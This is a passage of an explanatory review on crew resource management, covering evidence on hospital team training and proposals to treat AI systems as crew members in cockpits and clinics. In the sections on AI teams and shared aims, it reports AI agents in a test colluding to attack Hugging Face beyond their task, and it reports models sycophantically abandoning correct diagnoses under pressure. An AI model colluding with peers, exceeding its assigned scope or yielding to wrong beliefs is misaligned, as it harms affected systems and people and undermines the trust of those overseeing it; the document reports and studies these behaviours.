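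| Attitudes | Small effect (0.22) |
| Behaviour | Large effect (1.25) |
| Patients' outcomes | Not enough evidence to support an effect |

If scores are normally distributed, the average trained person scored better than about 89 percent of untrained people on behavior, but better than only about 59 percent on attitudes. In airline pilots, by contrast, training had a larger effect on attitudes than on knowledge. Hospital staff may already have approved of teamwork, which would leave little room for improvement, and they may not need to change their attitudes much to follow a new routine. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether the training helps patients. They asked for larger studies that follow staff for longer and in more than one hospital.

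A 2016 meta-analysis by Hughes and colleagues was more favourable, but it covered a much wider range of healthcare team training than CRM alone.

Later reviews have mostly confirmed that the evidence is stronger for changes in behaviour than for better patient outcomes. The systematic review *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* found that training reliably improved learning and behaviour. In one of its studies, simulation training for trauma teams cut resuscitation time by 16 percent. But two decades after Morey and colleagues counted errors in emergency departments, none of the studies reviewed had directly measured deaths, complications or long-term results for patients, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the clinical evidence as low or very low.

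There is more evidence on deaths in surgery. The review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* compares the VHA study with two others. Forse and colleagues found that the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 percent nine months after a training programme, but rose to 1.5 percent a year later. Duclos and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial in which deaths fell significantly in both the trained and untrained groups, with no significant difference between them.

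The reviewers attributed the lack of a difference in the Duclos trial to flawed methods, probably because staff and assessors knew which hospitals had the training. This is an odd explanation, since such knowledge usually makes a treatment look better than it is. The trial was also randomised, so it is less vulnerable to the problems that affected the VHA study, which has the more impressive result.

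### Why the results disagree

The labour ward trial shows most clearly how a study without a control group can mislead. The Adverse Outcome Index fell by 10 percent in the trained hospitals, which on its own would look like a modest success, but it fell by 21 percent in the untrained hospitals. Nielsen and colleagues suggested possible reasons, including other improvement projects, incomplete records, chance, and the effect of knowing that somebody was collecting data. Any of these could produce a favourable result in a before-and-after study, even if the course did nothing. The same thing happened in the Duclos trial.

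Hospitals that volunteer for training may also differ from those that don't. In *A human factors intervention in a hospital*, a study of the TeamSTEPPS teamwork course on a Norwegian surgical ward, the researchers chose the ward partly because its leaders were willing to take part. Such leaders might have improved the ward without the course. Results from willing hospitals show what training can do where managers want it. The Ontario checklist study came closer to showing what happens when everyone has to take part.

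Many programmes also combine teamwork training with other changes. *Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG* reports a 61.7 percent reduction in deaths after coronary bypass surgery in Brazil. The surgical teams trained in non-technical skills, but the surgeons also received coaching, and the hospitals took part in a registry that tracked their results. The researchers compared figures from before and after the programme, so they could not separate the effects of these changes from one another or from other developments in heart surgery. The VHA's programme also combined a course with checklists, briefings and a year of coaching.

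Reviewers also differ in which studies they include. O'Dea and colleagues looked for CRM-type training, while others have looked for non-technical skills, dedicated surgical teams or any kind of team training. A reviewer can therefore average the results of a four-hour class and a year of coaching as though they were the same treatment. Reviewers who include more before-and-after studies will probably also reach a more favourable answer.

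Some reviews also misreport the studies they cite. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* reports that deaths at the VHA's trained hospitals fell by almost 50 percent. They fell by 18 percent, and the 50 percent was how much larger that decline was than the one at similar untrained hospitals. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, another systematic review, states that the time to an emergency caesarean fell from 33.3 to 21.2 minutes after teamwork training. These are averages for two different groups of hospitals after the training period, so they don't show that any hospital became 12 minutes faster. Both mistakes make the training look more effective than the original researchers claimed.

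### What goes with better results

Programmes that continue for months have generally done better than single sessions. The VHA's hospitals had a year of coaching, and their death rates fell further the longer they took part. *Outcomes from a labor and delivery team training program with simulation component* (2012) reported better patient outcomes over 18 months on a labour ward that combined classes with simulation. Nielsen's trial followed patients' outcomes for only five months. Deaths rose a year after the programme that Forse and colleagues studied, which suggests that gains can fade, as improvements in airline pilots' attitudes did. *Enhancing Teamwork and Patient Safety Through TeamSTEPPS®*, a scoping review of that course, also supports training in phases with later reinforcement.

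More training doesn't always produce more learning. For her doctoral thesis, *Multidisciplinary crew resource management (CRM) in health care*, Clay-Williams randomly assigned 157 Australian health workers to a day in the classroom, a day in a simulator, both, or neither. The classroom group did better than the untrained group on knowledge and behaviour, but the group that had the classroom day and then the simulator did not. Only about 60 of the 157 completed the final assessments, so each group was very small and the people who stayed may not have been typical. The results are a reason not to assume that a simulator will improve any course, but they can't show that simulators are ineffective.

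People who run these programmes mention support from senior managers more than any other feature. *Interdisciplinary Team Training* describes how one team introduced training on a labour ward. Within a year, nurses were calling the obstetric staff together when a patient's condition changed. The team credited management support, energetic leadership, the inclusion of all staff, preparation for resistance, and continued work after the launch. Managers can make a practical difference because only they can close the operating rooms for a day or pay for staff to attend.

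After the WHO checklist had uneven results elsewhere, some of the researchers behind it reached a similar view. A paper by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues for a December 2017 conference described a twelve-part programme for introducing the checklist in South Carolina. Each hospital that joined set up a team of clinical and executive leaders, because the researchers thought the checklist would work only if surgical teams changed how they behaved.

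The other common feature is regular measurement. The VHA already had reliable figures for deaths after surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and its coaches asked each hospital how many operations had included a briefing. With such figures, a hospital can see whether staff use what they learned. Without them, managers may have only attendance lists and completed forms, which is close to what Ontario's hospitals published.

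The evidence for all these features is indirect. Hospitals with determined managers, good records and time for repeated practice are probably safer to begin with, and the studies did not assign better managers to hospitals at random. The case for repetition is the strongest of the three because the VHA found a larger effect with more training within its own programme. But the hospitals with the most quarters of training in a given year were the ones that had started earliest, and the directors had judged those hospitals ready.

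Health services could learn more from programmes they already plan to introduce by randomising the order in which hospitals start. The VHA, which needed about two years to reach all its surgical hospitals, could have done this. *THISTLE*, the protocol for a trial of training in obstetric emergencies, uses this approach in 12 large maternity units in Scotland. All the units get the course, but the researchers randomly allocated them in groups of four to start dates six months apart. The main measure is the share of full-term babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. The researchers can use the units still waiting to estimate how results would have changed without the training. They wanted this test because the course's earlier successes had come from single hospitals that were enthusiastic early adopters.

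## What would crew resource management ask of an AI crew member?

Some researchers want to adapt crew resource management (CRM) for crews in which one member is a machine. Shively and colleagues made an early case for this in 2018, in the NASA paper that gave the taxiing example. Automated systems could by then suggest courses of action, monitor a pilot and watch the surroundings, so they argued that designers should build these systems to work as members of the crew. They call this approach human-autonomy teaming. They draw design ideas from CRM training but report no trial.

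### NASA's list of skills

Cockpit systems already send pilots alerts. Shively and colleagues also wanted pilots to be able to question and correct the system. If a passenger falls ill, the system can compare nearby airports, but the pilot may know more about the hospitals around them. The pilot needs a way to enter that information, and the system has to use it to redo the comparison. It should also show how confident it is in a suggestion, so the pilot can judge how much to rely on it.

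The researchers then asked what each skill that airlines teach human crews would require of a machine. Briefing is only partly easy to automate, because the flight plan is already digital but the captain's concerns about the weather or the state of the aircraft usually aren't. The crew would need a special screen or voice channel to brief the system. The system might also store each pilot's communication preferences in a profile that follows the pilot between bases. Either the crew or the system could call for a new briefing, for example if the pilot's actions no longer matched the plan.

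Backup is harder for an AI crew member to provide. Human crews shift work away from an overloaded member, and an automated system could do the same when it detected stress or a heavy workload. But a pilot who missed the change would no longer know who was doing what, and an alert would distract someone already too busy. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the pilot start the transfer by voice or with a button. This keeps the pilot informed, but it relies on an overloaded person to ask for help.

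The pilot and the AI system would have to monitor each other. The system would check whether the pilot was completing tasks on time and planning ahead, and it might measure heart rate, blood pressure and gaze to detect whether the pilot was unfit to fly. If the pilot departed significantly from the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the system might have the authority to contact air traffic control or the airline, or in extreme cases to take over the aircraft. The researchers don't explain how a machine would decide whether an explanation was plausible. The pilot would need to see the reasoning behind the system's suggestions and some sign that the system was still working properly.

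Fear may keep a first officer from being assertive. An automated system has no such fear, so the difficulty is getting the captain to listen. A human colleague can change tone or touch the captain's shoulder, but a designer has to decide in advance when and how the system will interrupt. Too many interruptions would also cause trouble, so the researchers suggest a threshold of cost or risk that keeps the system from proposing a new route every time the wind shifts slightly.

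The human would remain pilot in command "for the foreseeable future". The captain would have to learn the system's abilities and limits, much as a captain learns how experienced a first officer is. For joint decisions, the system would need to evaluate an option the pilot proposed, give reasons for its own, and compare the two, none of which automation in 2018 could typically do. The researchers imagine a "scratch pad" where the pilot enters a plan and sees its estimated fuel use, arrival time and risk.

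All of this helps the crew maintain a shared understanding of the situation. If one pilot hears a clearance to 27,000 feet and the other hears 26,000, they will act on different plans until someone notices. A person and a machine start with less shared understanding than two pilots do, because the machine takes in far more sensor data and the person understands much more about what other people want.

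### A working agreement for a diversion

Shively and colleagues would write many of these decisions into working agreements, which set out in advance who does what and when that changes. In their example, a system may follow a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, and must then ask the pilot whether to continue. Airlines could write such agreements on the ground, where people have time to debate them, and crews could activate them quickly in flight.

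An agreement for a diversion could work as follows. Two pilots and an automated system are circling near an airport that has a thunderstorm over it. The aircraft burns 100 pounds of fuel a minute. It needs 4,000 pounds to fly to the alternate airport and land, plus a reserve of 3,000, so it has to leave with at least 7,000. It starts circling with 9,000, so the crew can circle for 20 minutes.

| Fuel left | Time left | What the system must do | What the pilots must do |
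|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 lb | 20 min | Announce the alternate, the 7,000 lb limit and the time left | Captain confirms or corrects them |
| 8,000 lb | 10 min | Report the weather at both airports and request a plan | Captain states a plan ("okay" does not count) |
| 7,500 lb | 5 min | If it has no plan, repeat the request aloud to both pilots | First officer also asks the captain to decide |
| 7,000 lb | None | Announce "Divert now" and display the route | Captain orders the diversion or gives a reason to stay |
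| 6,800 lb | 2 min over | If neither pilot has answered, alert the controller and the airline's dispatcher | Either pilot can stop the alert by answering |

*An illustration based on the principles in the NASA paper, with invented figures.*

The system may recalculate the fuel, collect weather reports and prepare a route without asking. It needs the captain's consent to change course or to tell the controller that the flight is diverting. It may fly the aircraft itself only if both pilots fail to respond to repeated checks, which the agreement treats as incapacitation. In every other case the captain decides, and may continue below the fuel limit if, for example, the storm has cleared and landing at the original airport is now safer. The system then stops recommending the diversion but keeps announcing the fuel level.

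The fuel limit is a "bottom line" like those in some airlines' checklists, except that a machine would monitor it. But the system would depend on its instruments. If it had relied on the total fuel gauge on United 173, its last warning could have come more than five minutes late. A working agreement would therefore also have to specify how the pilots check the system's figures.

### A software copilot that waits for an answer

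Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, put two CRM rules into working software. Their program acts as a copilot for short passenger flights within and around cities (urban air mobility). When it gives the pilot important information, it waits for an acknowledgement. The pilot considers its advice but makes the final decision.

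In one scenario, tall buildings interfere with the aircraft's GPS. The software compares the GPS position with those from two other sensors and treats a sensor as reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one of the others. It then warns the pilot that the GPS has become unreliable, and the pilot can agree or disagree. In the other scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing. The software reminds the pilot about the GPS, then recommends another landing site and explains why. The pilot can accept that site or ask for alternatives.

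The researchers checked the design with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model always follows a stated rule, whereas an ordinary test covers only the cases somebody thinks to try. Their model included the pilot as well as the software. One rule they proved was that the software does not switch sensors if the pilot disagrees that the current one is unreliable. They also translated the software's own rules into a form that a checking program could analyse, and ran 24 checks on the GPS scenario and 26 on the abandoned landing.

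The work exposed nine errors, five of them in the software's design. In two cases, the program failed to process the pilot's reply, once about the faulty sensor and once about the new landing site. In another, it could recommend a replacement sensor without checking that the replacement was reliable. Waiting for a reply is easy to state as a requirement, but the programmers still implemented it incorrectly.

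The proofs assume that the pilot always answers a warning about a sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the case of a busy pilot who doesn't answer to later work, although CRM teaches first officers to escalate in that situation. The rules also give the pilot the final decision, so a pilot who rejects a correct warning keeps navigating by the faulty sensor. The software did not exactly match the model of the whole team, so the two sets of proofs together do not guarantee how the finished system will behave. The researchers ran the software in a flight simulator but did not compare pilots with and without it.

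### Doctors with a "digital copilot"

Many later proposals ask more of the people than of the machine. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article in the journal npj Digital Medicine, drew lessons for doctors from the history of cockpit automation. Most of them work in eye hospitals and university eye departments in Britain, Germany and Austria, and three work in Lufthansa's flight safety department. They want clinicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot" and not as an autopilot, with the clinician as pilot in command. They make five proposals:

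- Hospitals should measure how well clinicians perform without AI and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice.
- Trainees should learn basic clinical skills before they use AI.
- The profession should agree on what every clinician who uses AI needs to know about it, including how it fails.
- Clinicians should practise in simulations where the AI is wrong, and should sometimes have to work without it unexpectedly.
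- Clinicians should understand what a system is doing well enough to reduce its role or switch it off when they lose track.

Their most direct evidence comes from a study of doctors who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When these doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests the people who grade its images, which shows that the first proposal is practical. But the article is an opinion piece with no new data, and it cites no trial of the five proposals together.

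Ong and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to write a working agreement with a language model. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system outside its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Language models can give wrong answers confidently, and Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can make them keep to clear limits and communicate uncertainty.

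### New lessons for pilots

Pollitt and colleagues describe similar ideas for airline crews in their 2026 review. They credit the call for an "AI-CRM framework" to Takacs and colleagues, who in 2025 predicted that AI would take over most monitoring and routine tasks while pilots handled abnormal situations. Courses based on the framework would teach crews to verify and challenge the AI's output, share work with it and avoid depending on it too much. The review is a position paper, and its five recommendations cover how airlines design, share and evaluate training but don't include the framework. *Human-AI Teams in Aviation* (Korentsides, Keebler and colleagues, 2024) had also recommended training for such teams and called for tests in real operations.

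The nearest thing to practical experience is *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026), a study of Turkish Airlines, where two of the three researchers work. The airline uses AI to help plan flights, schedule crews, predict maintenance needs and find patterns in safety data. These are mainly jobs for staff on the ground, so we can learn little from the study about AI in the cockpit. The researchers match AI skills to the competencies that airlines already assess. Under communication, for example, an instructor would look for "clear articulation of disagreement with AI outputs". They also recommend training scenarios in which the AI's advice is ambiguous, contradictory or poor.

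Sarikaya and colleagues also report that staff from cultures with high power distance may treat the AI's recommendations as the airline's own wishes and be slow to question them. Helmreich's group had raised a similar concern about autopilots. Uncertainty about who was accountable for a decision also discouraged people from challenging the AI. These observations are plausible, but the paper doesn't give the number of interviews, and its table of data sources lists only literature and documents. It also doesn't measure whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

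Proposals for airliners with only one pilot go further, because the AI would replace the colleague who normally catches the pilot's mistakes. Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) propose in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* that such flights be introduced gradually, beginning with cargo and simple routes. Pilots would practise resolving disagreements with an AI whose advice was late, incomplete or wrong. They would also practise giving it clear written or spoken requests, known as prompt engineering.

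The paper on training reports that structured requests improved task success by 64 percent in scenarios such as a diversion with little fuel. This figure, from another paper by two of the same researchers, is the rise in an average score from 2.8 to 4.6, so it doesn't mean that 64 percent more flights ended safely. The paper on training reports no trial of the proposed course.

The NASA proposal also tried to address something that training pilots to ask better questions does not: a pilot may still ask a question based on a wrong assumption. If the captain of United 173 had asked an AI for his landing weight, an AI that only answered the question could have calculated it correctly using more fuel than the plane would have left. A working agreement would require the AI to tell him that he would have less fuel than he assumed.

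### Language models as crew members

Researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in cockpit roles. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as the pilot monitoring in simulated emergencies on two types of light aircraft. The models read instruments and operated switches while the pilot flying kept control of the aircraft. Each model attempted 73 tasks three times. To succeed, it had to reach every goal without breaking a safety rule.

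The best model succeeded in 72.6 percent of its attempts, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4 percent of the tasks. Across all the models, about two-thirds of failed attempts achieved the critical goals, such as restarting an engine, but left other required steps undone. The models did not have the emergency checklist that a real crew would use, so the results may understate what they could do with one. Yuan and colleagues measured how well the models carried out procedures and did not test whether they would challenge a captain.

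*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. The researchers put 18 models into small teams of AI agents and scored eight kinds of teamwork, one of which they based on CRM. In the CRM tasks, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem while the main deadline approaches, much as the captain of United 173 became absorbed in a landing gear problem. The model has to bring the team back to the main goal in time. The senior teammate follows a fixed script with several branches, so the researchers control the problem each model faces. They counted only tasks the model could solve alone, so that a failure would reflect poor teamwork rather than lack of ability.

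OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 94 percent of the CRM tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 67 percent, and the weakest model 22 percent. Gemini had the highest average across all eight kinds of teamwork when the models ran at their default settings, so a high overall score did not guarantee a high CRM score. In CRM and four other kinds of teamwork, 61 to 88 percent of failures came after the model had recognised the problem. The Air Florida first officer also noticed something wrong but did not get the captain to act on it.

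Groups of AI agents can also cooperate too readily. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another and joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR, which attributed their behaviour partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

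Rules for such groups would therefore have to cover refusing and reporting a teammate as well as helping one. Wu and colleagues tested both, and the leading models passed at least 93 percent of those tests, but the teams had no more than five members. The NASA proposal also assumed that a human captain would be present to hear a warning. A group of agents may work with nobody watching, so its working agreement would have to name a person any agent can alert and specify which actions must stop until that person replies.

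## Do the lessons of human crews carry over to AI systems?

Proposals to give an AI system a place in the crew rely on an analogy with human crews. Human crews lost aircraft because someone withheld information, let an error pass or did not know that watching the fuel was his job. A pilot working with software can fail in the same ways, so supporters want designers to treat the AI system as a teammate and borrow the remedies airlines already use. Opponents regard the system as a tool. They think calling it a teammate encourages people to trust software for the wrong reasons and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

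### Teammate or tool?

Supporters of the teammate view point out that AI agents can now plan a task in several steps, act on their own and revise their work. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who still see these agents as fixed tools get too little out of them. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, says that machines must act as teammates "rather than mere tools".

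Lou and colleagues accept that an AI system, unlike a human colleague, cannot take full responsibility for a decision. It may also give way more readily in a conflict, and its answers may match what users expect to hear, which gives them false confidence. But people need fewer social skills to work with it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of the tool view. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, he thinks the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. A fuel computer, for example, can recalculate the remaining flying time every second and doesn't need to raise the subject the way a first officer would. Shneiderman also wants designers to decide carefully which responsibilities belong to people. His critics reply that a teammate does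 not have to be perfect or humanlike, and that supporters of the tool view test their idea on tasks much simpler than flying an aircraft in an emergency. The review describes the tool view as a minority position.

Some researchers also fear that people will lose control of AI systems they treat as teammates. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues in response that team members need not have equal authority. CRM supports this argument, since a first officer is a full member of the crew even though the captain has the final say.

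The analogy with a first officer is weaker on responsibility, because a first officer can lose their licence but nobody can discipline a program. If software contributes to an accident, investigators have to look at the people who built, bought and supervised it. Ong and colleagues similarly think that in medicine, developers, safety engineers and hospitals must share accountability with doctors.

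Part of the dispute is over what "human-AI team" means. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams and found five kinds. Researchers used the term for a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building, and also for two people and an AI flying a reconnaissance mission. A lesson from one may not apply to the other, so it is more useful to ask which parts of the comparison with a human crew hold.

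### Giving way without fear

Language models often adopt the opinion of a user who is wrong, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. An AI system can therefore have the problem that CRM set out to solve, even though it does not fear the captain as a junior officer might.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests this in medicine. Each model acted as a clinician, made a diagnosis, and then faced three turns of pressure from a patient who believed something else. The researchers varied how close the patient's wrong belief was to the correct diagnosis. When it was close, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief 32.1 percent of the time on average. Across the three levels of closeness that the researchers could score this way, the average was 23.2 percent. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, switched to the close belief in 10.7 and 15.7 percent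 of conversations, respectively.

This outwardly resembles the behaviour of the Air Florida first officer, who said the engine readings were wrong and then withdrew the remark within half a minute. But a captain has a great deal of authority over a first officer, while a patient has none over a doctor, so tests in which an authority applies the pressure are closer to a cockpit. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites benchmarks in which pressure from authorities and users could make models disregard what a medical image showed. It also cites Xiao and colleagues (2026), who found that models abandoned correct beliefs as clinical pressure on them increased. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models complied with illogical medical requests even without such pressure.

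The same paper reports that invented sources made models more likely to agree with a user when the sources came with the question, but less likely when they came after the model had answered. If this holds outside medical conversations, a captain should ask for the system's assessment before giving his own, as good captains already do with human crews.

Silence in human crews and sycophancy in AI systems have different causes, so they probably need different remedies. Airlines try to reduce fear by teaching captains to be approachable. Sycophancy is common in AI assistants that developers train on people's preferences, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. A friendlier captain would not change that training, and making the model friendlier may even do harm. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training language models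 to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. Developers have had some success with training models on artificial examples that discourage agreement.

The best model in Wu and colleagues' tests spoke up to a distracted senior teammate 94 percent of the time, but that teammate was another AI agent following a script. A human captain can give reasons, lose his temper or cite his experience, and the medical results suggest that such pressure would lower the score.

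### Warnings that pilots ignore or obey

Even a system that always warns of problems helps only if people respond sensibly. Pilots sometimes ignore warnings, as when the captain of Korean Air Cargo Flight 8509 kept rolling his aircraft while an alarm sounded repeatedly. They also show the opposite tendency, automation bias, which is to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without checking it against other information.

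Psychologists measured this bias in simulated flight tasks in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it responded about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students with no aid. Many of those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions, although reliable gauges contradicted them.

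A follow-up study in 2000 compared people working alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss what the aid missed and to follow it when it was wrong. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the aid's mistakes, but no less likely to miss what it missed. The results suggest that a second person won't automatically catch a machine's mistakes, though these were simple laboratory tasks.

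In 1998, Mosier and her colleagues also tested airline pilots. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through their data, and their attempt to make pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. The pattern still gives some support to the tool camp's worry, because a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague with its own responsibilities may feel less need to check it.

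More recent systems can give reasons for their advice, which should help a pilot judge it, but the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which explanations led people, including experts, to trust wrong advice. A meta-analysis described below found that AI helped people more when it explained itself. Both findings can be true because, if an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it will improve their average result but also make them more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

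Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with professional pilots. Thirty-two of them made a series of decisions about where to divert, with different versions of a support system:

- The recommendation version suggested up to three airports after an emergency began.
- The continuous version recommended nothing, but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the normal part of the flight.
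- A combined version did both.
- The basic version showed the same kinds of airport data with no AI.

The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, from the suggested airport to reasons for accepting it. They found that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond what the system covered, and that pilots decided faster when they had both the hints and the recommendations. Giving pilots continuous hints resembles the CRM practice of briefing the alternatives before anything goes wrong. The study covered decisions about only one type of problem and did not test whether the system could persuade a pilot who had already chosen badly.

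### Getting to know the system

In the 1986 simulator study, tired pilots who had recently flown together did better than rested pilots who had not. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues asked whether people also benefit from getting to know a machine. Sixty volunteers, nearly all regular video game players, played a surveillance game in which each flew one aircraft and a program flew another. Some first read a six-page description of how the program made decisions. Others practised with it for one round, and a control group did neither.

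Both kinds of preparation helped people find good joint strategies sooner. Those who had read the description found them fastest, but became so cautious that they missed high scores. Those who had practised took more risks and experimented more, but understood less well how the program worked. Players particularly valued knowing how the program chose its targets and which tasks it did better than they could. The program followed fixed rules, whereas a language model's behaviour is harder to describe in six pages. The researchers recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experiment, much as airlines combine classes with simulator flights.

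### Do people and AI perform better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provide the broadest evidence on this question, a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
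| Person with AI, against the person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

If scores are normally distributed, the 2026 figure means that the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. But a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

The 2024 results suggest a reason. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, presumably because people overruled good advice or did not know when to rely on it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports losses when combinations made decisions and gains when they created content, and no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 figure does not support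 the idea, for which those studies gave some hope, that newer systems would work better with people.

The meta-analyses found results that varied enormously between experiments, so they don't support the general conclusion of one review, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), that people cannot reliably judge an AI system's advice. In the 2026 meta-analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also sets it slightly too high, because either score may be high by chance. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

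For a flight crew, average performance also matters less than catching the rare mistakes that could destroy the aircraft, which is the main reason airlines carry a second pilot. An AI system might choose better airports than most captains and still, once in a thousand flights, choose one with a closed runway. These studies can't show how often the captain would notice such a mistake.

One result does fit CRM well. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI had separate parts of the task, and a working agreement sets out that division in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

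### Shared aims and shared mistakes

Airline pilots share their passengers' risk, so a captain can usually assume that the first officer wants the flight to succeed. An AI system doesn't share that risk, and in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents pursued aims outside their assigned task. CRM offers little guidance on this problem because it assumes that everyone on board is trying to do the job.

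Cross-checking works best when the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, both will miss the same error about one time in a hundred. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared weakness, both will miss about five errors in a hundred, and the second checker helps much less.

Human pilots share weaknesses too, especially if the same airline trained them. But two copies of one AI model have identical training, so the second copy may approve errors it would have made itself. Airlines could use models from different developers, though this may help less than they expect. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their results, but warned that different families may still make similar errors.

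### Flying with one pilot

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot of a large airliner fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid outside researchers to examine the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots awake in the cockpit.

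Cross-checking was one of the main reasons. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers had found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check in general. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake stood until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after one pilot had slept, and people can take up to 35 minutes to recover fully after waking.

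The second pilot also watches the first. In a simulation study that the researchers cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated, and existing sensors could not match a human observer's accuracy. A companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), covers flights with a single pilot from take-off to landing and cites US investigators' records from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, the investigators recorded 51 cases of a pilot becoming incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, they recorded 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot.

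The companion study points out a problem with using AI in place of the second pilot. The aircraft would have to be able to fly and land itself in case the only pilot collapsed. With that much automation, the pilot would spend most of the flight monitoring, a role in which people become bored and slow to react, and might suddenly have to make a difficult decision alone.

Both studies have limits. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they planned, some of the simulator experiments had few participants, and neither project tested an AI system built to act as a crew member. The studies show that the case for a smaller crew is unproven, but better technology could change that. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before it recommended going further.

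In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was working towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. The same month, the FAA said it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), the agency found that these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of smaller Citations. It also found poor records and improper training among the organisations that held the exemptions. The decision had nothing to do with AI, and because both groups of jets were flown by single pilots, the comparison can't show how much a copilot would have helped.

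### From proposals to a trial

Researchers have tested some CRM practices with AI systems, but usually one at a time and seldom with pilots.

| CRM practice | What researchers have done with AI |
|---|---|
| Getting to know a crew member | Bowers and colleagues compared three groups of game players |
| Reviewing the options before an emergency | Zhang and colleagues tested four systems with 32 pilots |
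| Speaking up to a senior colleague | Wu and colleagues tested 18 models with AI teammates |
| Waiting for an acknowledgement | Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked the software's logic and ran it in a simulator |
| Fixing roles in advance | Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work; Shively and colleagues proposed working agreements but reported no trial |
| Practising with an AI that is wrong | Ong and colleagues and Pechlivanis and colleagues proposed it |

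Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. A more useful trial would put airline crews in a full simulator with an AI system. It would deliberately include some events where the captain's plan is wrong and the AI's advice is right, and others where the reverse is true. If it included only the first kind, a system that pilots obeyed blindly would score well.

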